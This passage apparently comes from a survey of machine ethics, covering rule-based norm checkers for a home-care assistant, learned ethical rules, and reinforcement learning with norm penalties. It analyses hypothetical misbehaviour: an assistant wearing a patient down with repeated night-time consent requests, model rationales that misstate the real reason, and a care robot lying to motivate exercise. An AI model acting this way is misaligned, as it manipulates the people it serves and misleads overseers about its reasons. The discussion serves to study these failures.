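This trace is entirely faithful, but most patients couldn't read it. A plain translation would be, "I can't send you the list because you are not on your own care team and have not consented to disclosure to yourself." The patient would understand this and see that it is a bad reason, since R1 is supposed to protect her privacy and she cannot breach her own privacy by reading her list.

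A bad reason that is faithfully reported is still useful, because the nurse can see from it which rule needs an exception. A more persuasive explanation could have hidden the problem. Storing the principle behind each norm would also help. If the norm base recorded that R1 exists to give patients control over their medical information, the explanation could show that the refusal works against that purpose. The nurse would still have to judge whether the principle justifies the rule in this case.

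A language model's written rationale can have the opposite fault. If a model judges the email directly, it may write a clear and morally sensible paragraph about confidentiality, but nothing guarantees that confidentiality was the reason for its verdict. It might have refused because the email contained drug names. The reasons Voboril's loan checker gives have the same limitation, although many may be correct.

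Changing the facts is one way to test a rationale. Suppose the model's stated reason for refusing is that the daughter is outside the care team. If she joins the team and the model still refuses, that reason was at best incomplete. The checker would pass this test, because R5b stops applying once outside(daughter) is false.

A language model could still usefully rewrite the checker's trace in friendlier language, but it might add a reason the checker never used, for example that the daughter seems untrustworthy. Fixed sentence patterns like those in s(CASP) are duller but safer. If designers prefer a model's wording, they should keep the original trace with it so the nurse can compare the two.

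## Learning from the rule base

When the assistant refused to send the patient her own medication list, the nurse could see from the trace that R1 needed an exception, and she could write one by hand. Such gaps will be common in a hospital with hundreds of rules, so some researchers have a program propose new rules from cases that people have judged. Others leave the rules alone and train the agent to comply with them. The first approach adds rules to the norm base, where people can read and reject them, while the second changes the agent's policy, which contains no rules to read.

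### An exception for the replacement nurse

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules from labelled examples and background knowledge. As Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) describe the task in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, the learned rules and the background knowledge must together imply every positive example and none of the negative ones. The designer also lists which statements may appear as conclusions and which as conditions, because the search would otherwise be too large.

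Suppose the patient's regular nurse is ill and an agency sends a replacement, who asks for the medication list. The staff records cover only the permanent care team, so the checker treats her as an outsider and blocks the email. The head nurse, acting as judge, decides that the assistant should have sent it. She has already judged three other requests, and the learner may use three conditions:

| Person asking | Nurse | On duty with this patient | Sent by the agency | Judge's verdict |
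|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement nurse | yes | yes | yes | send |
| Nurse who left the team last year | yes | no | no | withhold |
| Temporary cleaner | no | yes | yes | withhold |
| Daughter | no | no | no | withhold |

No single condition is enough. An exception for nurses would include the one who left. An exception for people on duty, for people from the agency, or for people who meet both conditions would include the cleaner. Three candidates fit all four verdicts: a nurse on duty, a nurse from the agency, and a nurse from the agency who is on duty. The cases don't determine which is right.

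For an exception to a confidentiality rule, the narrowest candidate is the safest, because an exception that is too narrow causes a delay and one that is too wide causes a leak. The learner therefore starts with every condition that holds in the approved case:

```
R6(x):  nurse(x), on_duty(x), agency(x)  ⇝O  disclose(x)
```

R6 is a defeater like R2, so it only lifts the ban. A week later, the hospital sends one of its own nurses as a replacement. R6 doesn't cover her, so the checker blocks the email and the judge overrules it again. The learner now keeps only the conditions that both approved cases share, nurse(x) and on_duty(x). It then confirms that the shorter rule still excludes the other three people.

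A learner biased toward broad rules might have chosen "a nurse from the agency" after the first case. That rule would have let any of the agency's nurses get the list, including one who last saw the patient in the spring.

### What the existing rules contribute

The learner uses R1 to R5 as background knowledge. R5 already classes sending the list to an outsider as disclosure, so the learner only has to learn when disclosure is acceptable. R6 is about disclosure in general, so it will also cover printed copies once someone adds a norm that classes handing one over as disclosure.

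The designer still has to choose what kind of rule to look for. The learner could instead have produced a constitutive norm, under which a nurse on duty counts as a member of the care team. That would have the same effect in the home-care norm base, where only R5 mentions the care team. In a hospital's norm base, membership might also allow her to change the list, a permission the judge never approved.

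The reasoner can also use the norm base to test a proposed rule. Before R6 takes effect, the reasoner can rerun all the stored cases with R6 included and report every verdict that changes. If the learner had proposed on_duty(x) alone, the cleaner's case would have changed from "withhold" to "send". But this test finds only conflicts with cases that somebody has judged, so it would not have revealed the problem with "a nurse from the agency".

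Explanations let the judge correct a rule more quickly. If the trace for an email lists agency(x) among the conditions of R6, she can tell the designers that the agency is irrelevant without waiting for the hospital to send a nurse of its own.

### A principle from four cases

MedEthEx, the medical adviser system that advised a nurse to try again when a patient refused an antibiotic, learned its principle by inductive logic programming. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen built the system, which deals with a single dilemma in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and the health-care worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

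The developers gave each option three scores from −2 to +2 for how far it satisfies or violates the duties to respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. The program then compared the options duty by duty. For example, if accepting the refusal scored −1 on avoiding harm and trying again scored +1, the difference in favour of trying again would be 2. The learned principle sets how large such differences must be for one option to be ethically preferable to the other.

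The search for R6 began with the narrowest rule, whereas MedEthEx began with the widest, that every option is preferable to every other, and added conditions until the rule fitted the examples. The examples were four cases with agreed answers and four negative examples that the program made by swapping the options. The resulting rule was that a health-care worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if there is any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

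The scoring scheme allows only 18 cases of this dilemma. The program learned its principle from four of them, and the principle gave the accepted answer in the other 14. That is a good result from so few examples, but it depends on who supplied the answers. The developers derived them from a book by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and assumed that others in the field would agree. One disputed answer among the four training cases could have produced a different principle, and the program could not have determined which was right. A person had also made the hardest judgements, such as whether a frightened patient's refusal is fully autonomous, before each case was entered into the program.

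A second system, EthEl, used the same principle to decide when to remind elderly patients to take their medicine. A doctor entered when each dose was due, how much harm a missed dose could do, how much good the medicine could do, and how many hours would pass before the harm occurred or the benefit was lost. EthEl adjusted its scores as time passed. It reminded the patient once doing so ranked higher under the principle than leaving her alone, and if she ignored the reminder, it used the principle again to decide when to notify the doctor.

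EthEl's developers treated notifying the doctor as equivalent to trying again to persuade the patient. That is questionable, because a patient may not mind a second reminder but may object strongly to being reported. The developers planned to compare their systems' decisions with a trained ethicist's, which would have been a better test than the 14 cases.

### Rules from a chatbot's conversations

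A company's code of conduct may require a customer-service chatbot to be honest without specifying whether a particular sales pitch is dishonest. Dyoub and colleagues use learned rules to fill this gap. Their chatbot starts with a small answer set program, which includes a rule that incorrect answers are unethical. A trainer types in customers' questions and the chatbot's answers, and labels each answer. The system converts the text into logical facts, and a learning program called ILED revises its rules one case at a time. The system adds the new rules to the answer set program, which it uses to judge later answers.

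Their worked example has six cases:

| Case | Facts about the answer | Label | An answer is now unethical if … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no supporting evidence | unethical | it is an answer |
| 2 | supporting evidence | not unethical | it has no supporting evidence |
| 3 | exploits emotions, spreads a false belief | unethical | (no change) |
| 4 | exploits emotions, spreads no false belief | not unethical | it has no supporting evidence, or it spreads a false belief |
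| 5 | neither exploits emotions nor spreads a false belief | not unethical | (no change) |
| 6 | exploits emotions, spreads a false belief | unethical | it has no supporting evidence, or it spreads a false belief and exploits emotions |

After the first case, the program classified every answer as unethical, which fitted the data so far. The third row looks like a mistake, because the rule at that stage does not cover the facts listed for that case.

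The last revision is a bigger problem because it added a condition that no case in the table required. The previous rules already classed the sixth answer as unethical, and none of the acceptable answers spreads a false belief. The added condition lets a chatbot spread a false belief without breaking the learned rules, as long as it does so calmly and has some evidence to cite. The original rule on incorrect answers might still apply, but only if somebody has marked the answer as incorrect.

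The extra condition makes the rule narrower, which is risky here because a narrow definition of "unethical" lets more bad answers through. A narrow exception to R1, by contrast, protects the patient. Designers therefore have to decide for each kind of rule whether the learner should prefer narrow or wide ones.

Dyoub and colleagues tried the method on a small set of examples and left testing in real chats for later. They argue that inductive logic programming suits ethics because it can learn from few examples and produces rules that people can read. Readability is an advantage, since anyone can spot the unnecessary condition in the final rules. But "exploits emotions" is already an ethical judgement that somebody has to make for every new answer before the rules can apply.

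Pre-release tests also cannot cover rules that an agent learns after its release. Costantini therefore proposes constraints that the agent checks while running. Each constraint specifies which events trigger it, what should hold over a given period, and what the agent should do otherwise, such as replacing one of its own components. For the home-care assistant, a constraint could require the nurse to review every email sent under R6 within two days, and have the agent suspend R6 if she doesn't. Costantini also wants learned ethical rules to be able to override behaviour that designers built in. That would be dangerous unless people reviewed the learned rules at least as carefully as the original design.

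### One decision at a time

Common-law judges also build up rules from cases, but each judge gives a reason for the decision and must respect earlier decisions. In *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning*, Ilaria Canavotto and John Horty (2022) use this practice as a model for building a norm base. They discuss applying it to a robot childminder and to moral judgement in medicine.

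In their account, a decision records the considerations on each side, the outcome, and the reason for it. Each decision also ranks reasons, because the judge's reason must have outweighed everything on the other side. Later judges may decide as they like, provided their decisions don't make the ranking inconsistent.

For example, suppose the judge lets the replacement nurse have the list because she is on duty, although she is outside the care team. "Nurse on duty" now outranks "outside the care team". Next month another replacement asks for the list, but the patient has told the assistant to keep it within the team. A second judge may withhold it because of the patient's objection, which the first judge didn't have to weigh. If the second judge does, the objection outranks "nurse on duty" from then on. Without an objection, though, the second judge couldn't withhold the list just because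 the nurse is outside the team, since that would reverse the first decision.

Under this method, nobody has to foresee the patient's objection when writing the exception for replacement nurses. Several people can also add decisions independently. But the order of the cases matters. If the first judge had withheld the list because the nurse was outside the team, the second judge would have had to do the same in any similar case. A hospital using this method would need someone with the authority to overrule a bad early decision, as higher courts do.

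### A judge who corrects the reason

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning in *Acting for the Right Reasons*. Their agent learns a task by trial and error, while a shield restricts it to actions that conform to the moral reasons the agent recognises. A moral judge gives feedback on particular cases, and an algorithm uses this feedback to improve the set of reasons the shield uses. Dargasz describes a first implementation, with initial experiments, in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025).

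For the home-care assistant, such a correction might be, "You should have sent the list, because a nurse on duty asked for it." The program can then add a rule with that reason if the norm base has none, or raise the existing rule's rank if it is too low.

This correction gives the program more information than the verdict "send", which left three candidate rules. It can also expose a right action done for the wrong reason. If the assistant sent the list because the person asking came from the agency, a judge would approve after seeing only the email, but not after seeing the reason.

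The method depends on the judge describing her own reasons accurately, and people sometimes justify a decision with a reason that did not lead to it. Rerunning the stored cases can also help catch this. If her stated reason would change several of her earlier verdicts, she has probably left something out.

### Turning verdicts into penalties

The norm base can also help an agent learn to avoid trouble before the checker has to intervene. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that reaches a private road, finds that it may not enter, and has to turn back. If the street leading there is one-way, the car has to break one rule or another. A car that had learned from its norms in training could have chosen a different route from the start.

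The supervisor's verdicts serve as penalties in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains the agent to pursue several goals at once. For each action in each situation, the agent keeps separate estimates of the points and penalties it will eventually receive. After each move, the theorem prover checks whether the norm base forbade it, and if so, the agent receives a penalty. The estimates include later penalties at a discount, so the agent can learn to avoid a permitted move that often leads to a violation.

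Neufeld combined the two estimates in two ways. One adds them, with a weight for compliance. The other gives compliance strict priority, so the agent keeps only the actions with the best compliance estimate and then picks the one that earns the most points. The size of the penalty does not affect which policies count as compliant, because making it ten times larger multiplies every policy's expected penalties by ten and leaves their order unchanged. With the weighted sum, somebody still has to find a large enough weight.

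In the one-ghost game, penalties alone left far more violations than the check did. In the larger maze with two ghosts, Neufeld trained each player for 300 games using the weighted sum and tested it over 1,000:

| Penalty in training | Check during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten in 1,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 90.8% | 1,545.91 | 1,669 |
| yes | no | 91.9% | 1,228.40 | 34 |
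| no | yes | 91.1% | 1,216.41 | 43 |
| yes | yes | 90.4% | 1,204.47 | 21 |

In this maze, penalties alone worked about as well as the check alone. Neufeld suggests that the trained player learned to avoid some of the places where two scared ghosts could trap it. With strict priority, however, the player stayed where it started, because it could never eat a ghost there.

An agent trained with penalties can also fail to learn a permission. When Neufeld added a norm that allowed the player to eat blue ghosts, the supervisor applied it immediately, and a player under its control ate 831 blue ghosts and no orange ones in 1,000 games. The player trained with penalties ate only 18 blue ghosts. Its description of the maze included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours, so it could not learn to treat blue and orange ghosts differently. After Neufeld listed the two colours separately, it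 ate 813 blue ghosts and 20 orange ones.

The home-care assistant could have the same problem with R2. If its description of each case recorded only whether the recipient was on the care team, it would learn to withhold the list from the daughter even when the patient had consented. Someone has to compare the norms with the agent's description of its surroundings to find such omissions, and Neufeld warns that this could become unworkable in complex settings.

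### Counting violations

These penalties are the same whether an action breaks one rule or several, which makes contrary-to-duty obligations hard to learn. Suppose the list has leaked to the daughter. If the records keep the disclosure as a fact for the rest of the day, R1 remains violated whatever the assistant does, and every action receives the same penalty. The assistant then has no incentive to follow R4 and tell the patient.

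Neufeld solves this with a new version of the supervisor that counts the violations for each action. It records a violation whenever the logic can prove that something is obligatory but cannot prove that it is the case. After the leak, keeping quiet would add a violation of R4, but telling the patient would not.

The test was the game in which a merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market. He must stay out of dangerous areas, but he cannot avoid the first one, and if bandits attack him there, he must negotiate by handing over his goods. With plain penalties, he took the right route but fought the bandits, because the penalty for fighting was no higher than for negotiating and he could keep his goods. With violation counting, he handed over the goods.

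The merchant chooses each action in three steps:

1. Keep the actions with the best long-term compliance estimate.
2. Among these, keep the ones with the fewest violations now.
3. Among these, choose the one that earns the most points.

Because the long-term estimate comes first, the merchant may break a rule now to avoid more violations later. On a map with four dangerous areas, he entered the second because the detour around it would have forced him through two more. That seems right for a merchant, but a home-care assistant that reasoned this way might leak the list to one relative today to avoid two leaks it expected next week.

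Counting violations also treats all rules as equally important, so in the group chat the trained assistant would make the same mistake as the supervisor's scoring and leave the ambulance crew without the list. Neufeld suggests weighting violations as an extension.

Running the theorem prover at every step also makes training slow. Neufeld therefore wrote a program that goes through every combination of the facts used in the norms, counts the violations for each action, and stores the results in a table called a normative filter. The table took 484 milliseconds to build. Training over 3,000 games then took 21 milliseconds instead of 4,542. But every additional fact doubles the size of the table. The merchant's norms involve only a handful of facts, though a norm base with 30 would have more than a billion combinations.

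### Relaxing strict priority

Strict priority can go wrong when every useful action carries some risk, as it did for the player that never left its starting position. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, describes the same problem in a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Any journey could end in a collision, so the car stays in the garage and ignores its passenger.

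Their players use neural networks, which can handle far more situations than a table of estimates. The researchers describe in temporal logic what would violate each norm and attach a penalty to each violation. A small program tracks each norm during the game, and the network receives the results along with a description of the maze. The researchers penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance because an agent also complies with a norm when the norm does not apply, so rewards would let it gain more simply by prolonging the game.

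To choose the penalties, a program tries 100 different combinations, trains five players with each, and keeps the combination with the highest value of

average game score ÷ highest possible score + the sum of bʳ × compliance for each norm

Here r is the norm's rank, with higher numbers for more important norms. Compliance is 1 if the players never violate the norm and falls towards 0 as violations increase. The designer chooses b, and larger values bring the result closer to strict priority.

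Suppose one policy scores 0.01 lower than a second on a major norm of rank 2 but 0.2 higher on a minor norm of rank 1, and their game scores are equal. If b is 10, the first policy loses 10² × 0.01 = 1 and gains 10 × 0.2 = 2, so the program selects it. If b is 100, the first policy loses 100² × 0.01 = 100 and gains only 100 × 0.2 = 20, so the program selects the second.

Neufeld and colleagues set b to 10 and tested conflicting norms. One bans eating ghosts. A more important one requires the player to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points, so an ideal player eats exactly one. In some tests, a contrary-to-duty obligation also required the player to stop for a turn after eating a ghost. They used two common learning methods: DQN, which estimates the value of each move, and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly. Each row below shows the average for 20 trained players, each playing 10,000 games.

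| Norms | Method | Violations of the duty to eat a ghost, per game | Violations of the ban, per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | PPO | 0.727 | 3.644 | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| ban only | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| ban and duty | PPO | 0.036 | 1.032 | 81.7% | 909 |
| ban and duty | DQN | 0.406 | 0.093 | 18.1% | 44 |
| ban, duty and stop | PPO | 0.033 | 1.099 | 90.0% | 1,030 |

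With PPO, the players came close to the ideal of one ghost per game. They also learned to stop afterwards, violating that obligation only 0.003 times per game. With DQN, they broke the more important norm in about 40 per cent of games and lost most of them. The search had chosen the penalties for PPO, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the results show that the same norms and penalties can lead to very different behaviour under another learning method.

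The players also had trouble with a permission, as in the 2022 experiments. PPO players whose norms allowed them to eat blue ghosts ate 0.73 per game, compared with 1.82 for those without norms. Neufeld and colleagues think the description of the maze probably made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart.

In a test with three norms, raising b improved compliance with the most important norm only slightly and made compliance with the less important one much worse. That is a good reason to keep b modest in Pac-Man. In home care, choosing b is an ethical decision, because it determines how many breaches of confidentiality a small improvement in emergency care can justify. A hospital's policy is unlikely to contain such a number, and a nurse could approve ranking R3 above R1 without having an opinion about b.

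The search for penalties also takes a lot of computation. Training one player for 20 million steps took about five hours on a single processor core, so 500 players would take about 2,500 hours. The researchers had to repeat the search for each set of norms. An earlier method that calculated the penalties exactly would have been impractical in this maze, since it needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a much smaller environment.

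### What a trained policy leaves out

Neufeld points out that a trained agent's estimates retain only one kind of information from the norm base, which is how likely violations are from a given point. The trained assistant does not apply any rules, so if it emails the list to the daughter, nobody can look up which rule it misapplied.

An engineer can give the case to the supervisor afterwards. If the supervisor finds no violation, the norm base may be too permissive, and the engineer has to correct it and retrain the assistant. If the supervisor finds a violation, its trace shows which rule the email broke but not why the assistant learned to send it. Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO has the same limitation.

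Neufeld suggests restarting the supervisor whenever the trained agent chooses an action with a violation count above zero, so that the supervisor can store a violation report. This adds little overhead and preserves some transparency, but it produces no record of permitted actions, which the nurse also needs.

Leaving the checker connected after training is safer, but the trained agent can still follow the old rules after they change. Suppose the judge approves R6 in the morning and a replacement nurse asks for the list at noon. The checker would allow the email immediately, but an assistant trained under the old rules might not send it because it had learned to expect a penalty.

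## Whether following the rules amounts to acting ethically

Suppose the home-care checker finally works as intended. The records are current, every message passes through it, and the nurse has corrected the rules. The case for saying that the assistant now acts ethically has three premises:

1. People can state ethical requirements as rules with exceptions.
2. The people concerned can agree on the rules.
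3. An agent that complies with the rules and can say why is more trustworthy as a result.

### Features that change sides

Moral particularism is the view that rules cannot capture ethics. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. The main argument for it is that a feature that counts against one act can count in favour of another. Suppose an email would tell the daughter something new about her mother's health. If the mother has just come home from hospital and wants her family to understand what happened, the fact that the email contains this news is a good reason to send it. If she is hiding an illness from them, the same fact is the main reason not to. A rule that always gives this fact the same weight gets one case wrong, and particularists doubt that any list of exceptions could cover every such reversal.

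A defender of defeasible rules can reply that R1 was never meant to hold everywhere, since exceptions such as R2 can block it. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) add in *Taking Principles Seriously* that particularists readily accept that people use rules in moral reasoning. Particularists reject a one-size-fits-all approach, which a rule-based theory doesn't have to take.

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues show how a program can change the weight of a feature. Their example is a smart home that saves electricity. Having the lights off is always worth 1. Poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening but 0 at night, when people don't need to see. Every ten minutes, the house checks for lights that are on and switches one off if the resulting total would be positive. The total is 1 − 10 = −9 in the evening, so the light stays on, and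 1 at night, so it goes off. Each set of weights has a guard formula, a condition such as "night" that determines when those weights apply. Engineers can then use model checking to test whether the residents' most important values, such as safety, are respected in every context.

A designer still has to write the guards, which are the conditions under which each context applies. Dennis and colleagues require that if two contexts can occur together, they must give the same value to anything they both mention. Suppose the designer adds a "fire" context in which being able to see has a high value. Fires can happen at night, and the "night" context gives being able to see a different value, so she has to change the guard "night" to "night and no fire". She would have to make another change for a resident who gets up at three in the morning to take a tablet.

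A program can therefore represent any exception that somebody has thought of, but the reply doesn't answer the particularists' doubt that people can think of enough exceptions in advance. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues similarly argue that the most important norms are too vague and too dependent on context to be of much use unless whoever follows them can reason about how to apply them. The objection is less damaging for an assistant that only handles messages about one patient than for a robot that can go anywhere in a hospital, because fewer kinds of case can arise. But even in one home, a new kind of case will probably arise eventually.

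### Whose rules

In some families, an adult daughter expects to manage her mother's treatment and would find R1 insulting. In others, the mother would be horrified if her daughter saw the list. The hospital's lawyers might want a signed form for every disclosure. Each of these views is defensible, but the norm base can contain only one version of R2, most likely the hospital's.

Asking more people whether a rule is ethical doesn't necessarily settle the question. Dennis and Fisher point out that populations generally don't agree on the right answer to many versions of the trolley problem, and that small changes in presentation make people judge the same kind of case very differently. A group's approval of a rule may depend on which example its members saw first.

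The best reply is that people can agree on a rule for different reasons. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) models utilitarianism and egoism, which judge actions by their consequences, alongside Kantianism and divine command theory, which judge them by duties. The two kinds of theory sometimes reach the same verdict, though always with different justifications. A utilitarian might support R1 because patients who fear leaks hide symptoms from their doctors. A Kantian might support it because the patient has a right to decide who knows about her health.

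The utilitarian and the Kantian may disagree as soon as someone proposes an exception to R1. Suppose the daughter is a pharmacist who might notice a dangerous combination of drugs, but the patient has refused consent. The utilitarian may want an exception here, and the Kantian probably won't. Much of a norm base consists of exceptions, so agreement on R1 alone leaves much of it unsettled.

Hospitals already deal with disagreements about ethical rules among human staff. Nurses work under confidentiality rules that some of them would have written differently, and hospitals rely on law, professional bodies and ethics committees to settle disputes. They can do the same for software. This gives the rules some authority, although they can still be wrong. Writing the rules down also helps, because anyone who objects to a rule can identify it and take it to the committee.

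### Keeping to the letter

An agent can follow every rule and still defeat the rules' purpose. Suppose the daughter asks for the medication list one evening. The checker blocks the email, and the assistant asks the patient for consent. The patient says she would like to think about it. She has neither agreed nor refused, so the rule for missing consent still applies, and the assistant asks again ten minutes later. It keeps asking through the night until she says yes so that she can sleep.

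```
R1(daughter)   applicable: forbids disclosure
R2(daughter)   applied: consent(daughter), recorded 04:10
Verdict        send(daughter) is allowed
```

The assistant emails the list. It has violated none of the five rules, and its explanation, that the patient consented, is accurate. But R2 exists so that the patient can decide who sees her information, and the assistant wore her down by asking repeatedly until she gave up deciding. It could do this without ill will because it ranks actions by how fast they settle a request, and no rule limits how often it may ask.

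If the designers banned repeated requests and requests at night, the assistant might learn to ask while the patient is on the phone, or to put the question in the middle of a long message about her appointments. Each new rule closes one gap, but an agent rewarded for settling requests still has a reason to use the next gap.

Strict compliance can also prevent an ethical action. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle that could greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident by breaking a traffic rule. People would want it to break the rule, but a checker that enforces the rule without exception would stop it. They conclude that verifying such a vehicle would have to mean guaranteeing that it always takes certain considerations into account, rather than that it never does certain things. Whether a vehicle has taken a consideration into account is much harder to test than whether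 an email left the mail server.

The premise about trust is easier to defend if it only compares agents with and without a norm base. If the system logs permitted actions as well as violations, the nurse will see dozens of requests for consent in one night and know that R2 led to the disclosure. An agent without explicit rules could learn the same trick, and it would be harder for her to find out why it worked. The norm base therefore gives the hospital good reason to trust that it can catch and correct the assistant's mistakes, but much weaker reason to trust the assistant when nobody is watching it.

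### One case under several principles

One way to go beyond a fixed list of rules is to give the agent general ethical principles and have it apply several of them to the same case. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present a software library for this purpose, whose name stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents". A designer describes a situation by listing the possible actions, what they cause, what the agent intends, and how good or bad each outcome is. HERA then tests the actions against principles such as these:

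- The utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total value.
- The Pareto principle permits an action unless some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.
- The principle of double effect permits harm as an unintended side effect of a greater good, but not as a means to it.

Lindner and colleagues applied all three to the trolley problem and two other dilemmas. In one, a boat with four people aboard is about to sink, and the crew can save three of them by throwing the biggest overboard. In the other, a care robot tries to get an elderly man, Mr. Smith, to exercise by falsely telling him that it will be sent to the junkyard if it can't motivate him.

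| Action | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | required | optional | permitted |
| Throw the man overboard | required | required | permitted |
| Lie to Mr. Smith | required | optional | forbidden |

"Required" means that the principle forbids inaction, and "optional" means that it permits both choices. Double effect does not apply to inaction, because inaction has no direct consequences in these models.

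In the model of the lie, Mr. Smith's false belief is worth −1, his good health 5 and his poor health −5. The utilitarian principle requires lying because it has the higher total value. The principle of double effect forbids it because the robot uses the false belief as a means to improve his health. The Pareto principle permits either choice because each is better in one respect.

HERA's verdict in the boat case depends on its definition of a cause, under which an action causes an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without it. The biggest man would have drowned anyway, so by this definition throwing him overboard doesn't cause his death. Many people would disagree, and they can see which definition to dispute.

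Lindner and colleagues give three reasons for using several principles. More people may accept an action that passes more of them, a robot can hesitate and ask a person when the principles disagree, and designers can give robots different moral personalities. For a home-care assistant, asking is the most useful of these. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that people found morally difficult, so disagreement may be a good signal that the assistant should ask. Choosing a personality for the assistant would only bring back the question of whose ethics it should follow.

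*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds a Kantian principle to HERA. As Dennis and colleagues state it, if an action uses someone as a means, one of its goals must also benefit that person. The lie to Mr. Smith would apparently pass this test because, although it uses him, its goal is his own health. Kant condemned even well-meant lies, so the formula seems to leave out part of his view, an omission that could have gone unnoticed if the principle had been stated more vaguely.

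HERA depends heavily on whoever describes the situation. Nallur notes that people must build its causal models and that the agent cannot use new information to revise them.

### A transplant under three theories

A shared vocabulary can also show what information each ethical theory requires. *Formalization of Ethical Theory* (Goertzel, writing as zariuq, 2022) describes the Formal Ethics Ontology, a project to define the main ethical theories in SUMO, a general-purpose ontology with more than 20,000 concepts and 80,000 statements. The project's first worked example is a transplant.

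In the usual version of the case, a surgeon could save five dying patients by taking the organs of one healthy person. Goertzel simplified it to one dying patient and one healthy one, and wrote a rule for each theory:

- Deontology: the surgery happens if there is informed consent.
- Virtue ethics: the surgery happens if there is consent and the surgeon is practically wise.
- Utilitarianism: the surgery happens if and only if utility is greater after it than before.

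For each theory, the project includes a very simple proof that derives the surgery from the rule and suitable facts. The deontological rule requires a record of consent, the virtue rule also requires an assessment of the surgeon's character, and the utilitarian rule requires numbers. Only the utilitarian rule specifies what happens if its condition fails. The other two don't specify whether a surgeon may operate without consent, the question that makes the case a dilemma.

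The hardest part of each theory is still missing. For example, somebody has to label the surgeon "practically wise". *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) formalises a virtue theory in more detail, using a calculus that researchers had already applied to duties and consequences. But it defines emotions using utility functions and leaves open where those functions come from.

In all three rules, the conclusion is also that the surgery *happens*, but the ethical question is whether the surgeon *may* perform it. SUMO can express permission, but Goertzel explains that the export to theorem provers did not yet handle modal operators such as "it is permitted that" very well. This is a serious limitation for a compliance checker, because if a surgeon operates although utility will fall, the facts contradict the utilitarian rule and the prover would find an inconsistency instead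 of a violation. Standard deontic logic avoids this by distinguishing what is obligatory from what is the case.

The problem lies mainly in the translation. Many provers accept only first-order logic, in which one can generalize about things but not about properties or other statements. According to *Converting the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology to Typed First-order Form* (2023), the translation loses everything in SUMO that is strictly higher-order. *Higher-Order Aspects and Context in SUMO* (Benzmüller and Pease, 2012) had already proposed a way to keep modal statements by translating them into classical higher-order logic. *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory* (Brown, Pease and Urban, 2023) translated a larger fragment of SUMO for an interactive prover, and *Solving Quantified Modal Logic Problems by Translation to Classical Logics* (Steen, Sutcliffe and Benzmüller, 2025) tested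 automated provers on modal problems translated in a similar way. A version of the transplant case with permissions therefore looks feasible. Goertzel also mentions that modern provers don't seem to work well with numbers, a problem that better support for modal logic would not solve.

### Can each theory contain the others?

Goertzel also conjectures that each of the three theories can embed the other two, and outlines how this might work. The conjecture has no formal proof, and Goertzel is unsure how easy it would be to find one. The project's informal support for it is that Kantians and utilitarians also write about virtues, as the philosopher Martha Nussbaum notes, and that utilitarians have discussed rules since at least John Stuart Mill.

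Some embeddings would be easy to construct but not very informative. A deontologist could adopt the single rule "maximise utility", and a utilitarian could give every broken promise a very large negative value. If the numbers were large enough, the translated theory would give the same verdicts as the original, but for different reasons. The assistant might tell the patient that it withheld her list from the daughter because disclosure scored −1,000,000, when the original reason was that she had not consented. An agent that has to explain violations would need an embedding that preserves the reasons as well as the verdicts.

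Even without such a proof, formalising a theory can expose problems in it. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) encodes the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument for a supreme moral principle. Automated provers helped find hidden issues in the argument.

### Tests derived from general principles

Kim and colleagues want to derive ethical tests from general principles and use data about people only to find out whether an action passes them. They begin with the agent's action plan, which states an action and the reasons for it. A shoplifter's plan might be, "If I want something on display in a shop and can get away with stealing it, I will steal it."

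Under their generalisation principle, the agent must be able to believe rationally that everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way while those reasons still held. For an agent a with reasons C and action A, they write this as:

```
◇a P( ∀x (C(x) ⇒x A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )
```

Here ◇a means "a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", and ⇒x means that x takes the reasons to justify the action. Filling in a particular plan produces a test proposition. The shoplifter's test proposition is false, because if everyone stole under these conditions, shops would improve their security and he could no longer get away with it. Whether shops would do so is a factual question that researchers could put to shop owners.

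Two further principles each add a test. An action must create at least as much utility as any available alternative that passes the other tests, and it must not interfere with another person's ethical action plan without informed consent. In one example, a driver pulls out of a side street without waiting for a gap in the traffic. This is dangerous and fails the utility test where nobody expects it, but it can be acceptable where other drivers expect it and make allowances. The principle stays the same and only the facts about local drivers change, which answers particularism better than adding another exception would.

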